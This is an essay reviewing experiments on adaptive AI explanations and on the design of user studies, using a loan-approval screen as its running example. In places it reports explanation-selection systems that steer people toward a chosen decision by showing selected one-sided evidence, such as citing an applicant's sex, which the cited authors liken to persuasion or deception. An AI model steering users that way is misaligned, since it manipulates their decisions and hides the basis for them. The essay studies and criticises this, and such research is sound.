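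Earlier studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI would have raised their accuracy, and the AI alone would have done better still. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for reviews and 65% for law questions. They also paid a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which nobody could earn just by following the AI.

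For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and the other groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. A one-sided explanation supported only the AI's answer, by highlighting words in a review or giving a short argument for its answer to a law question. A two-sided explanation also supported the second most likely answer. An adaptive explanation was one-sided when the AI's confidence was above a threshold and two-sided when it was below.

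The adaptive rule came from a pilot with beer reviews and a simpler model. One-sided explanations had slightly improved people's accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, where two-sided explanations had done less harm. Since an AI makes more of its mistakes when its confidence is low, showing one-sided explanations at high confidence and two-sided ones at low confidence seemed likely to combine their advantages. In one case from the main study, the AI wrongly called a book review positive with 62.7% confidence, and the adaptive screen highlighted the most positive sentence in one colour and the most negative in another.

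The threshold for the reviews was the AI's median confidence after calibration, 89.2% for beer and 88.9% for books. Half of the reviews therefore had two-sided explanations, including some where the AI was more than 85% confident.

In all three tasks, people agreed with the AI's low-confidence predictions less often when they saw arguments for both answers than when they saw an argument for one, which was the purpose of the adaptive explanations. But people who saw adaptive explanations did not make significantly more accurate decisions than people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence (p = 0.31 for beer, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for law). The other explanations did not improve accuracy over the prediction and confidence alone either. On beer reviews, people scored 82% without help, 89% with the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a one-sided explanation.

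Poor explanations don't seem to be the reason, because participants did no better with adaptive explanations for which a researcher had chosen the most convincing phrases by hand. But 70% of these participants found the AI's help useful on beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure. The gaps were similar for books (65% and 49%) and for law questions (63% and 45%), where people wrote all the explanations. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but a bank that chose its display by user satisfaction would probably have picked the adaptive one.

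Experiments with newer language models have also found that explanations persuade people more than they help them to spot mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made 308 participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

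### Why less agreement did not mean more accuracy

When the AI is usually right, it is hard to improve accuracy by making people more doubtful of it. In both review tasks, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews and 24 of the 25 high-confidence reviews.

Suppose the two-sided explanations reduce agreement by a fraction $a$ on the wrong predictions and by $b$ on the right ones. A review is either positive or negative, so a person who rejects a wrong prediction gets the review right, and one who rejects a right prediction gets it wrong. The change in the number of correct decisions is

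$$7a - 18b$$

People become more accurate only if $a$ is more than $18/7$, or about 2.6, times $b$. If the explanations make people reject both right and wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often, people correct 0.7 mistakes on average and introduce 1.8 new ones. If agreement with right predictions falls by only five points, agreement with wrong ones has to fall by 27 points for people to get one more review in 50 right, which raises accuracy by two points.

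The same calculation works for any threshold. If a share $p$ of the predictions below it are right, $a$ must be more than $p/(1-p)$ times $b$:

| Low-confidence predictions that are right | How large $a$ must be |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 9 times $b$ |
| 72% (the 25 reviews) | More than 2.6 times $b$ |
| 60% | More than 1.5 times $b$ |
| 50% | More than $b$ |

A lower threshold makes the requirement easier to meet, but it leaves more of the AI's mistakes above the threshold, where people see only the case for the wrong answer. If a yes-or-no model is calibrated, its predictions are right at least half the time even when it is least sure. Explanations that increase people's doubt equally for right and wrong predictions therefore can't raise accuracy at any threshold. To raise accuracy, explanations have to help people tell which predictions are wrong.

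A two-sided explanation appears beside both right and wrong predictions, so its presence shows only that the AI is unsure, which the confidence figure already shows. The user still has to read both arguments, compare them with the review and decide which is stronger. On a law question, a user who rejects the AI's answer must also find the right one among the other three. If the user has only an even chance of finding it, $a$ must be twice as large.

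The confidence figure alone was also hard to improve on because people could use it to make their own rule. Suppose someone accepts all 25 high-confidence predictions about beer and judges the other 25 reviews alone, with the 82% accuracy of unaided participants. They would get 24 of the high-confidence reviews and 20.5 of the others right, or 89% overall, which is the average for people who saw only the confidence figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the low-confidence reviews could have been harder for people too, but some participants did describe such a strategy. In a sample of 409 written answers about how people had used the AI, 90 mentioned its confidence, and 24 of those gave a cut-off. The cut-offs averaged 83% for beer and 89% for books, not far from the threshold in the software.

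No rule based on confidence would flag the one wrong prediction in the high-confidence half. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a system could sometimes give reasons to doubt its prediction even when the user agrees with it. But with 24 right predictions for every wrong one, $a$ would have to be more than 24 times $b$.

A counterargument can accompany any answer, so information that appears mainly beside wrong answers would be more useful. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the system provided sources. An inconsistency gives the user a reason to doubt that particular answer.

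### When the inputs are uncertain

A single confidence figure doesn't show which part of a case is doubtful. A loan model might have an exact record of missed payments but only a rough estimate of a self-employed applicant's income. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) tested two ways of adapting an explanation to this kind of uncertainty, which comes from the measurements rather than the model.

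Participants rated wines from 0 to 100 and accepted those above 50, with help from a model that used five chemical properties. The ordinary explanation was a bar chart of how much each property had raised or lowered the predicted score. The "show" version added a range to each bar for how much its length might change if the measurement was off. The "suppress" version reduced the bars for uncertain measurements and gave more weight to the others. In one example, the alcohol reading could be wrong by one percentage point, so alcohol's contribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3. Participants knew about the adjustment and could compare the two sets of bars. A fourth version combined both changes.

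After exclusions, the researchers analysed 131 people's answers. The average number of correct decisions out of 15 was:

| Explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.6 |
| Show | 12.0 |
| Suppress | 13.9 |
| Show and suppress | 13.6 |

Showing the uncertainty made people about three seconds slower on each wine without improving their decisions. Suppressing it increased their trust, and they made more correct decisions than with the ordinary explanation. The paper's text calls the difference in correct decisions significant, but its summary of the hypotheses does not.

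These results favour suppression partly because Wang and colleagues kept the model's predictions good throughout, so people who trusted it more were bound to do better. They acknowledge that they did not test whether trust was appropriate. If the model had often been wrong, the same increase in trust could have made people less accurate.

In interviews for the same project, one participant used a range to support what she already believed. She thought a low level of vinegar taint should improve a wine, but in the model it had a slightly negative effect on this one, −0.1. When she saw that the figure could be off by 1.0, she added a point to her estimate. A loan officer who likes an applicant could do the same with an uncertain income.

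An exploratory analysis suggests that the same display could reassure some officers and unsettle others, depending on how well they tolerate uncertainty. When the ranges were visible, participants who said they tolerated uncertainty well stayed closer to the model's score than those who did not. Those who tolerated it poorly were much more confident with the suppressed version than with the ordinary one.

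### A threshold for the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) also used fixed thresholds, but applied them to the user's trust instead of the model's confidence. Participants answered each of 30 questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's prediction and confidence. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The next prediction came with reasons to believe it if the rating was below 5, and with reasons it might be wrong if the rating was above 8.

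People can make mistakes by trusting an AI too much or too little. When trust was high, doctors whose own diagnosis differed from the AI's accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Most of the experiments used a simulated AI and explanations by GPT-4o. One tested a real assistant, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, on school science questions with 30 people in each group. These are the results when trust was below 5 or above 8:

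| | Same display throughout | Display based on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

In the simulated tests, showing the same kind of explanation every time generally worked worse than showing it only when trust was low or high. When making diagnoses, doctors who always saw supporting reasons were less accurate than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that always showing explanations exposes people to more misleading ones, which lowers their trust in explanations in general.

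Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. When participants saw supporting reasons, they had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high.

The rule would also be hard to use at a bank. Participants found out after every question whether the AI had been right, while a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. The software also needed a new trust rating from participants for each question. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of their methods reliably detected very high or low trust.

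### Learning which explanation to show

A designer can let software try different displays and learn which ones help, instead of choosing a threshold in advance. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) did this for Quizbowl, a trivia game whose clues appear word by word and get easier. Players gain more by answering early but lose points for wrong answers. Players always saw the AI's best guess, and the software could add the AI's other guesses with their confidence, similar past questions, highlighted words, or a suggestion about when to answer. There were 20 possible combinations.

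The software used the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record to predict how well the player would score with each combination. It usually chose the combination with the highest predicted score but sometimes tried one it had less data on. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after slot machines with unknown payouts.

Twenty experts played 144 questions in a tournament, and 20 amateurs answered 60 questions alone. In both groups, players with the learned displays scored higher than those who saw every explanation or a random selection. Experts with the learned displays also beat the AI playing alone, while amateurs roughly matched it. But the paper reports no significance tests, and the amateurs were divided among five displays, so at least one group had four members or fewer.

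The experiment also provides little evidence on whether explanations should depend on confidence. The software chose a combination at the start of each question and kept it throughout, so it could not respond when new clues changed the AI's confidence. With experts, its choices took about 60 questions to settle, with the list of other guesses favoured at first and highlighted words later. The amateurs' games ended at 60 questions, so the software may have had little time to use what it learned about them.

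In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) collected data, then fixed the rule, then tested it. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for an imaginary person. The system could show an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a button that revealed both, or no help.

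Offline reinforcement learning uses records of past choices to estimate which action leads to the best results in each situation. The records came from 142 people who each made 24 decisions with randomly varied help. The researchers divided these decisions into 64 situations, based on factors such as the person's skill and how much they enjoyed demanding thought. With four kinds of help, each combination of situation and help had an average of about 13 decisions. When the goal was accuracy, the method ignored later rewards, so it simply estimated how often people chose correctly with each kind of help.

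In two tests with 316 and 964 people, those who got help chosen to improve accuracy did better than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In some groups, they also did better than the AI. Rules designed to help people learn about exercise were much less successful. They had a clear advantage over the accuracy rule only in the first test, and only for people who disliked demanding thought.

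The gains in accuracy depended on information that no real system has. The researchers set one input, meant to represent the AI's uncertainty, according to whether the recommendation was right. The rule learned to give recommendations mainly when they were right and to withhold them, or hide them behind the button, when they were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic. Since there were only two sets of exercises, a system with this information could have recommended the other set whenever its first choice was wrong.

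The experiment therefore shows how useful withholding advice would be if the system could identify its mistakes perfectly. A system that relied on real confidence scores would also withhold much good advice. On Bansal and colleagues' reviews, withholding every low-confidence prediction would have hidden 18 correct predictions along with seven wrong ones.

### Choosing which reasons a person reads

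In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a learned rule for explanations written by a language model. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from random forests that were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short comment on how each fact about the person might affect the prediction. It had no access to how the random forests worked, so its comments gave plausible reasons for the recommendations, not necessarily the real ones.

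Showing all the comments, or showing them one at a time in random order, did not significantly improve accuracy. Li and colleagues then used the data to build a model of how each comment changed people's decisions. For every case, the software also predicted what a person would decide alone and combined this with the random forest's recommendation. The result was a "target" decision that was more accurate on average than either. In simplified form, the value of showing a comment $r$ was

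$$U(r) = \log \frac{P(\text{person chooses the target after reading } r)}{P(\text{person chooses the target now})}$$

The software chose comments that it predicted would move the person towards the target, taking into account the comments that could follow. It stopped when no further comment seemed likely to help.

In tests with 447 people on income and 397 on reoffending, people who saw the selected comments followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw any of the other displays. They were also more accurate than people who saw comments in random order or in order of importance. For reoffending, though, the improvement over seeing only the recommendation was not significant. They read about three comments per case instead of nearly five, but the smaller number doesn't explain the gain, because the selected comments still led to more accurate decisions in a further experiment where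 every group saw the same number.

The comments worked by presenting selected evidence. For income, 64% of the comments supported the recommendation when it matched the target, compared with 11% when it didn't. People therefore saw mostly one side of the case, selected by the software. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method with a different target to make judges harsher towards a particular group.

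A system could use the same calculation more openly. If it has worked out a better answer than the one on the screen, it could show that answer, with reasons for and against it. The person could then accept or reject the answer, instead of moving towards it without knowing that it exists.

### Fixed thresholds or learned rules

Learned rules have produced larger gains than the fixed confidence threshold, but they also had more information to work with:

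| Rule | What determines the display | Data needed about users |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: fixed | The AI's confidence | A pilot to choose the displays |
| Srinivasan and Thomason: fixed | The user's stated trust | A trust rating after every case |
| Feng and Boyd-Graber: learned | The question, the AI's confidence and the player's record | About 60 questions per expert before the choices settled |
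| Buçinca and colleagues: learned | Whether the AI was right, and the user's skill and thinking style | 24 decisions from each of 142 people |
| Li and colleagues: learned | The recommendation and a forecast of the user's decision | An earlier experiment and a pilot |

None of the three experiments with learned rules included a confidence threshold for comparison, so their gains could come from learning how people react to explanations or from better information about who is likely to be right. Buçinca and colleagues' rule had access to the correct answers, and Li and colleagues' rule had a forecast of the person's own judgment. A simple threshold might have done well with the same information. Srinivasan and Thomason's results also suggest that a rule that depends on something about the user can be useful without being learned.

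A fixed confidence threshold is much easier to maintain than a learned rule. If a bank replaces its model, it can recalibrate the new one on past loans without involving any officers. A learned rule may need new data on how officers respond, because the new model will make different mistakes and its explanations may read differently. Officers' responses also change as they gain experience, so Li and colleagues recommend updating the data continually.

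Learned rules carry a greater risk of steering people because the software is rewarded for the decision a person makes, however it brings that decision about. Feng and Boyd-Graber warn that their explanations could just as well be called persuasion, or even deception. In Li and colleagues' income task, one of the comments most often chosen to make people accept a prediction of high income was that the person was male. That may have made the prediction more convincing, but a bank would not want its officers to approve loans because the applicant is male.

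A fixed rule can also steer people, because whoever sets it decides when they see arguments against the model's answer. But a bank can explain the rule to its officers in one sentence, such as "When the model's confidence is below 70%, this screen gives reasons for both outcomes." An officer who knows the rule can allow for the missing counterarguments when the screen gives reasons for only one outcome.

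## How well user experiments can test such rules

To find out whether a loan screen should change with the model's confidence, researchers have to vary both the display and the confidence, then measure whether people decide better. Few experiments have done all of this. The conclusions an experiment can support depend on who took part, what they gained from a good decision, when they saw the advice and which cases the researchers chose.

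### Amateurs, professionals and pay

The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. Most recruited novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. Novices are suitable for testing a consumer app, but someone who has never approved a loan can't easily tell a good reason from a bad one, so their reaction to an explanation may not resemble a loan officer's.

Many of the decisions are also imaginary. A written scenario can describe a deadly flu or a parole hearing, which no experimenter could arrange, but participants lose nothing by choosing badly. Researchers can give them a stake by paying for accuracy. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers whose participants were online workers, and 47 of the papers described a basic payment plus a bonus. The review's text gives 41 as the number that described only a basic payment,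 but its other counts imply 36. With flat pay, a careless answer earns as much as a careful one. Kaur and colleagues warn that money may motivate participants more than the imagined stakes do. A study that changes the story from an overdraft to a mortgage but pays the same for both may reveal little about the effect of stakes.

Professionals are harder to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff tested a shift-planning prototype. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who knew shift planning well, and four were nurses. The researchers had developed the prototype in several rounds, including a design session with an experienced planner. The prototype suggested changes to a plan for 22 fictitious nurses, such as giving someone a day off instead of an early shift. Each participant judged six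 suggestions that came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six that didn't.

Eleven participants found the reasons meaningful and useful, and of the 49 comments about explanations, 32 were positive and four were negative. The reasons also drew attention away from the shift plan, whose median share of viewing time fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, although three people missed the reasons entirely. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. From interviews alone, the reasons would have seemed to make more difference.

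With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. If each person's two scores correlated at about 0.5, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of more than one suggestion in six. The researchers also didn't classify the suggestions as right or wrong, so even a clear rise in acceptance would not have shown that the plans got better.

A separate part of the study showed that people can misread displays of uncertainty. The prototype drew a band around its forecasts of staff absences and demand for care, with a wider band for a less certain forecast. When the researchers asked for the most uncertain days, participants often chose those where the band was highest, not widest, even with a note on how to read it. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 3.94 out of 7 with the bands and 5.00 without. Because the bands and the reasons appeared in different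 tasks, the study can't show whether reasons matter more when a forecast is uncertain.

Each participant tried every version, which removes differences between people from the comparison. If people's responses to two versions have a correlation of 0.5, 16 people who try both give as precise a comparison as 64 who try one each. But the first version can influence how people respond to the second, and seeing both draws attention to the difference, as seems to have happened with stakes in the surveys about accuracy and explainability. These effects may matter less for an adaptive screen, since its users would see the display change anyway.

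### Advice at once or after a first answer

In some experiments people see the AI's advice immediately, while in others they answer first, so researchers can count how often the advice changes their minds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used this two-step design with predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades, finances and family background, gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students.

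The analysis covered 283 people in four groups. One group saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw which facts had mattered most, either as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as written text. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong.

The written text was the most persuasive. After reading it, people with no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched in 51.1% of cases when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

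These percentages come from an exploratory analysis, without a significance test for each subgroup. The researchers collected the data in two rounds. In the first, they made up the AI's suggestions and tested highlights against no explanation. In the second, a working model produced the suggestions, charts and texts. The change of AI could therefore explain some of the text's advantage over no explanation, but it wouldn't explain why beginners in the text group followed right and wrong advice almost equally often.

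Spillner and colleagues planned to compare the formats but found that many people barely read the explanations. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them.

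Comparisons between confidence levels are harder to interpret if people read explanations mainly when they disagree with the model. People probably disagree with a model more often when its confidence is low, because those cases are harder and the model makes more mistakes. An explanation could then seem to work differently at low confidence only because more people read it.

Asking people for a first answer also affects their final one. People who had spent longer on their own answer were less likely to give it up, and Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first. A loan officer who sees the prediction as soon as the application opens has not committed to an answer, so a two-step experiment may underestimate how much the officer would rely on the prediction.

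### When confidence carries no information

Many researchers choose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions at each confidence level, as Cau and colleagues did with digits, reviews and share prices, and Warren and colleagues did with fact-checks. This gives them plenty of confident mistakes to study and lets them vary confidence without varying correctness. But it makes the model's confidence useless to participants, since a prediction made with 95% confidence is no more likely to be right than one made with 62%.

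Suppose a screen uses one display to make people follow confident predictions 10 percentage points more often and another to make them follow unsure predictions 10 points less often. Assume that each display has the same effect on right and wrong predictions. For 100 yes-or-no predictions, half of them confident, the number of correct decisions would change as follows:

| | Balanced experiment | Errors cluster at low confidence |
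|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions: right, wrong | 25, 25 | 48, 2 |
| Unsure predictions: right, wrong | 25, 25 | 36, 14 |
| Effect of more agreement when sure | 0 | +4.6 |
| Effect of less agreement when unsure | 0 | −2.2 |

The second column has the same proportions as Bansal and colleagues' reviews. People behave the same way in both columns, but in the balanced experiment a rule that raises or lowers agreement according to confidence can neither improve nor worsen decisions. Changing the display could still improve decisions there if it helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and did so better at one confidence level than the other. The balanced design can detect that benefit, but a bank would also want to know the gains and losses in the second column.

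Researchers can instead keep the model's mistakes as they are. In the experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), the AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the task, which was typical of its performance. But this makes the effects of confidence and correctness harder to separate. Suppose people ignore confidence and follow 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, because wrong advice often looks implausible. In the second column of the table, they would follow 88% of the confident predictions and 79% of the unsure ones. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for an effect of confidence.

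Confident mistakes are also rare in realistic sets of cases. If all participants judge the same 50 cases with these proportions, only one will be a confident mistake, and any conclusion about such mistakes will depend on that case's particular features.

Researchers can also set how informative the AI's confidence is. *Learning to Trust* (2026) used generated confidence scores from which an ideal observer could judge with 97% accuracy whether an answer was right. In another condition, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. A similar experiment could vary how informative confidence is, from useless to realistic, to find the point at which an adaptive explanation starts to help. However, invented scores don't reflect what made a particular case hard for the model, so they might not match the explanations.

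### Why interactions need so many people

The main effect of an explanation is the average difference it makes. An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as the effect of an explanation at high confidence minus its effect at low confidence. If this interaction differs between lending and medicine, there is a three-way interaction between explanation, confidence and context.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains why interactions are so hard to measure. To estimate a main effect, researchers compare the averages of two halves of the sample. A two-way interaction involves four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, and the errors in all four add up. If $N$ people each make one decision and the results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors are

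$$\text{main effect: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{two-way: } \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{three-way: } \frac{8\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

(Gelman derives the first two, and the third follows in the same way.) For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With accuracy around 72%, $\sigma$ is about 0.45, and the number of people needed is roughly:

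| Size of the effect | Main effect | Two-way interaction | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 640 | 2,500 | 10,200 |
| 5 points | 2,500 | 10,200 | 40,600 |

Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect itself. A table for medical trials in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern, with the required number rising from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks. Collecting several decisions from each person reduces the number of people needed, but doubling the decisions doesn't halve it, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

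Small studies are also likely to exaggerate the interactions they find. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, it has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman calculates that when it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. By the same arithmetic, the share-trading experiment, with 734 decisions, could reliably detect an interaction between one explanation and confidence only if it was at least about 29 points, roughly the size of the interaction found for highlights.

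But Gelman stresses that the factor of 16 depends on how large the interaction is. A rule for changing explanations is useful only if the better explanation changes with the model's confidence. If reasons for the prediction work better than reasons for both outcomes at every confidence level, the bank should always show reasons for the prediction, however much their advantage varies. If one display is 10 points better when the model is sure and 10 points worse when it is unsure, the interaction is 20 points, and about 640 people would be enough to detect it. If each difference were five points, researchers would need about 2,500.

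### What participants need to know

Even a large experiment can be hard to interpret if participants don't know what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) make this their central argument in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (first circulated in 2024 as *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*). They argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the information in the experiment.

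In a well-specified loan decision, participants would know the possible outcomes (repayment or default), their choices (approve or refuse), and a scoring rule that gives the value of each choice under each outcome. They would also know enough about how the cases arise to work out the odds, including how common defaults are and exactly what "62%" means.

The scoring rule can change what counts as good reliance. If a repaid loan earns the bank £100 and a default costs it £400, a loan officer should approve only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. If the AI says "likely to repay, 62%", the officer should refuse the loan, even though the prediction is probably right. A study that measured agreement with the AI would count that refusal as a failure to use it.

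The same argument casts doubt on the usual meaning of overreliance. Suppose a calibrated model predicts repayment with 90% confidence, the officer knows nothing else about the borrower, and the borrower defaults. The officer followed advice that turned out to be wrong, but made the best decision available. Hullman and colleagues would judge the decision by its expected score given what the officer knew.

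One paper examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of these, the decisions had right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only seven scored the answers by the same rule that determined participants' pay. A January 2024 draft of the paper counted six adequate studies out of 35, so the exact share depends partly on judgement.

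A common problem was that researchers told participants the model's overall accuracy but then showed them cases on which it did better or worse. Cau and Spano's loan experiment had this problem too, since the model was right on only five of the eight cases participants saw, well below its usual accuracy.

If participants have all the information, researchers can look for the source of their mistakes. Participants may misjudge how often borrowers default, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or know the odds and still choose badly. An explanation might help someone interpret an application, but it won't correct a mistaken belief about the default rate.

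In *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, Hullman (2024) reports meeting some resistance to these ideas. One objection is that vague tasks are more realistic because people outside the laboratory rely on their own goals and experience. Hullman replies that participants don't bring those goals to the study. A person deciding on an imaginary loan has no bank to protect, and each participant will imagine different goals. *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* (2023) discusses another objection, that scoring rules will confuse people. They can, but leaving out the rule doesn't make participants' answers easier to interpret.

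*Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) raises a more serious difficulty, though not as a direct reply. When people depart from the "rational" answer, the standard used to define that answer may be wrong for the task because it ignores their circumstances. The ward managers, for instance, knew that their colleagues' wishes mattered, but the program's suggestions ignored those wishes. A score based only on the program's information could have counted a sensible refusal as an error. Hullman and colleagues suggest counting the person's own prediction as part of the available information, then judging how well the person chooses between it and the AI's. This works for a forecast, but it is less clear how to apply it to a shift plan that has to balance fairness against staffing.

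The criticism also doesn't apply to simple comparisons, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. If researchers assign displays at random and one group makes more accurate decisions, the display caused the difference, whether or not participants knew the best strategy. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations did not improve accuracy, and that result is therefore still evidence against their rule. But claims that people trusted an AI too much need to meet the stricter standard.

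Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate the most that an explanation could improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from the fact that software computes an explanation from the case and the model's prediction. Someone who could already use both perfectly would learn nothing from it. An explanation can only help real people use that information better, so its benefit can't exceed the gap between the best possible score with the information and the best possible score without it. In a medical example, the gap was about a quarter of the score without the information. A bank could calculate this gap separately for confident and unsure predictions. If the gap was tiny for one of them, testing explanations there would have little point.

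### Measuring whether users can predict the system

Better experiments also need better measures. Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire for perceived predictability, the feeling that one can tell what a system will do. They started with 60 statements and cut them to six using expert reviews, interviews and a study with 200 people. One of the six is "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average.

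The statements cover three aspects of predictability: whether the system seems predictable overall, whether the user has seen enough of it, and whether it behaves consistently. People who rated one aspect highly tended to rate the others highly too (correlations of 0.88 to 0.90), so the questionnaire mostly measures one thing.

In their experiment with the sentiment program, people saw 20 outputs, then predicted its answers for new sentences. They found the program more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts of the same information, but did not predict it any better. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less accurately but found it no less predictable, although each noisy version had only 25 participants. The simple correlation between how predictable people found the program and how many answers they predicted correctly was 0.05. In a statistical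 model that also accounted for trust and other factors, people who found the program more predictable predicted it somewhat better, while those who trusted it more did worse.

Researchers could use the questionnaire alongside a prediction test to identify a display that creates false confidence. But the two together don't measure whether users know when the system is wrong. A loan officer might correctly predict that a model will reject everyone with a short credit history and still not know whether it should. To test a rule about confidence, researchers should also ask users how likely each of the model's predictions is to be right and compare their answers with the outcomes.

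### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment could use several hundred completed loans, with a model that the researchers have calibrated on other loans. They would set a threshold in advance, such as 80% confidence, and randomly assign loan officers to five groups:

| Group | Shown above the threshold | Shown below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidence figure only | Confidence figure only |
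| 2 | Figure and reasons for the prediction | Figure and reasons for the prediction |
| 3 | Figure and reasons for both outcomes | Figure and reasons for both outcomes |
| 4 | Figure and reasons for the prediction | Figure and reasons for both outcomes |
| 5 | Figure and reasons for both outcomes | Figure and reasons for the prediction |

Group 4 gets the rule that designers usually propose, and group 5 gets its reverse. Researchers would compare groups 2 and 5 with groups 3 and 4 to find the better display below the threshold, and groups 2 and 4 with groups 3 and 5 to find the better one above it. Each comparison uses everyone who saw an explanation, so it is as precise as an ordinary main effect.

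Officers would see the advice immediately, as they would at work, and a separate group would judge the same loans without AI. Every loan would appear with every display, so that an unusual loan couldn't distort the results for just one display. Right and wrong predictions would appear in the same proportions as in real use. After the main test, officers would judge a second set of loans with more high-confidence mistakes, to show whether giving reasons for a prediction makes such mistakes harder to catch. This order would keep the added mistakes from lowering officers' trust in the AI during the main test.

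All officers would know how common defaults are, what the confidence figure means and how much each kind of mistake costs. Their pay would depend on the same score that the researchers analyse. The researchers would also record how often officers followed right and wrong advice, how long they took and how useful they found the display.

The comparison between groups 1 and 4 needs the most people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy below the threshold, researchers need about 2,500 below-threshold decisions across the two groups. If each officer judges 40 loans, half of them below the threshold, about 125 officers could supply these decisions. Doubling that to allow for similarities among each officer's decisions gives 250 officers, or 125 per group, and about 625 across all five groups. This is nearly three times the number of doctors in the chest X-ray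 experiment, so several banks would probably have to take part. To learn whether the answer depends on context, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in at least one other field, such as medical diagnosis.

If group 4 made the best decisions, the bank should vary the kind of explanation with the model's confidence. If group 2 or 3 did best, it should show the same kind every time. If no group did better than group 1, the bank would need a reason other than better decisions to show explanations at all.
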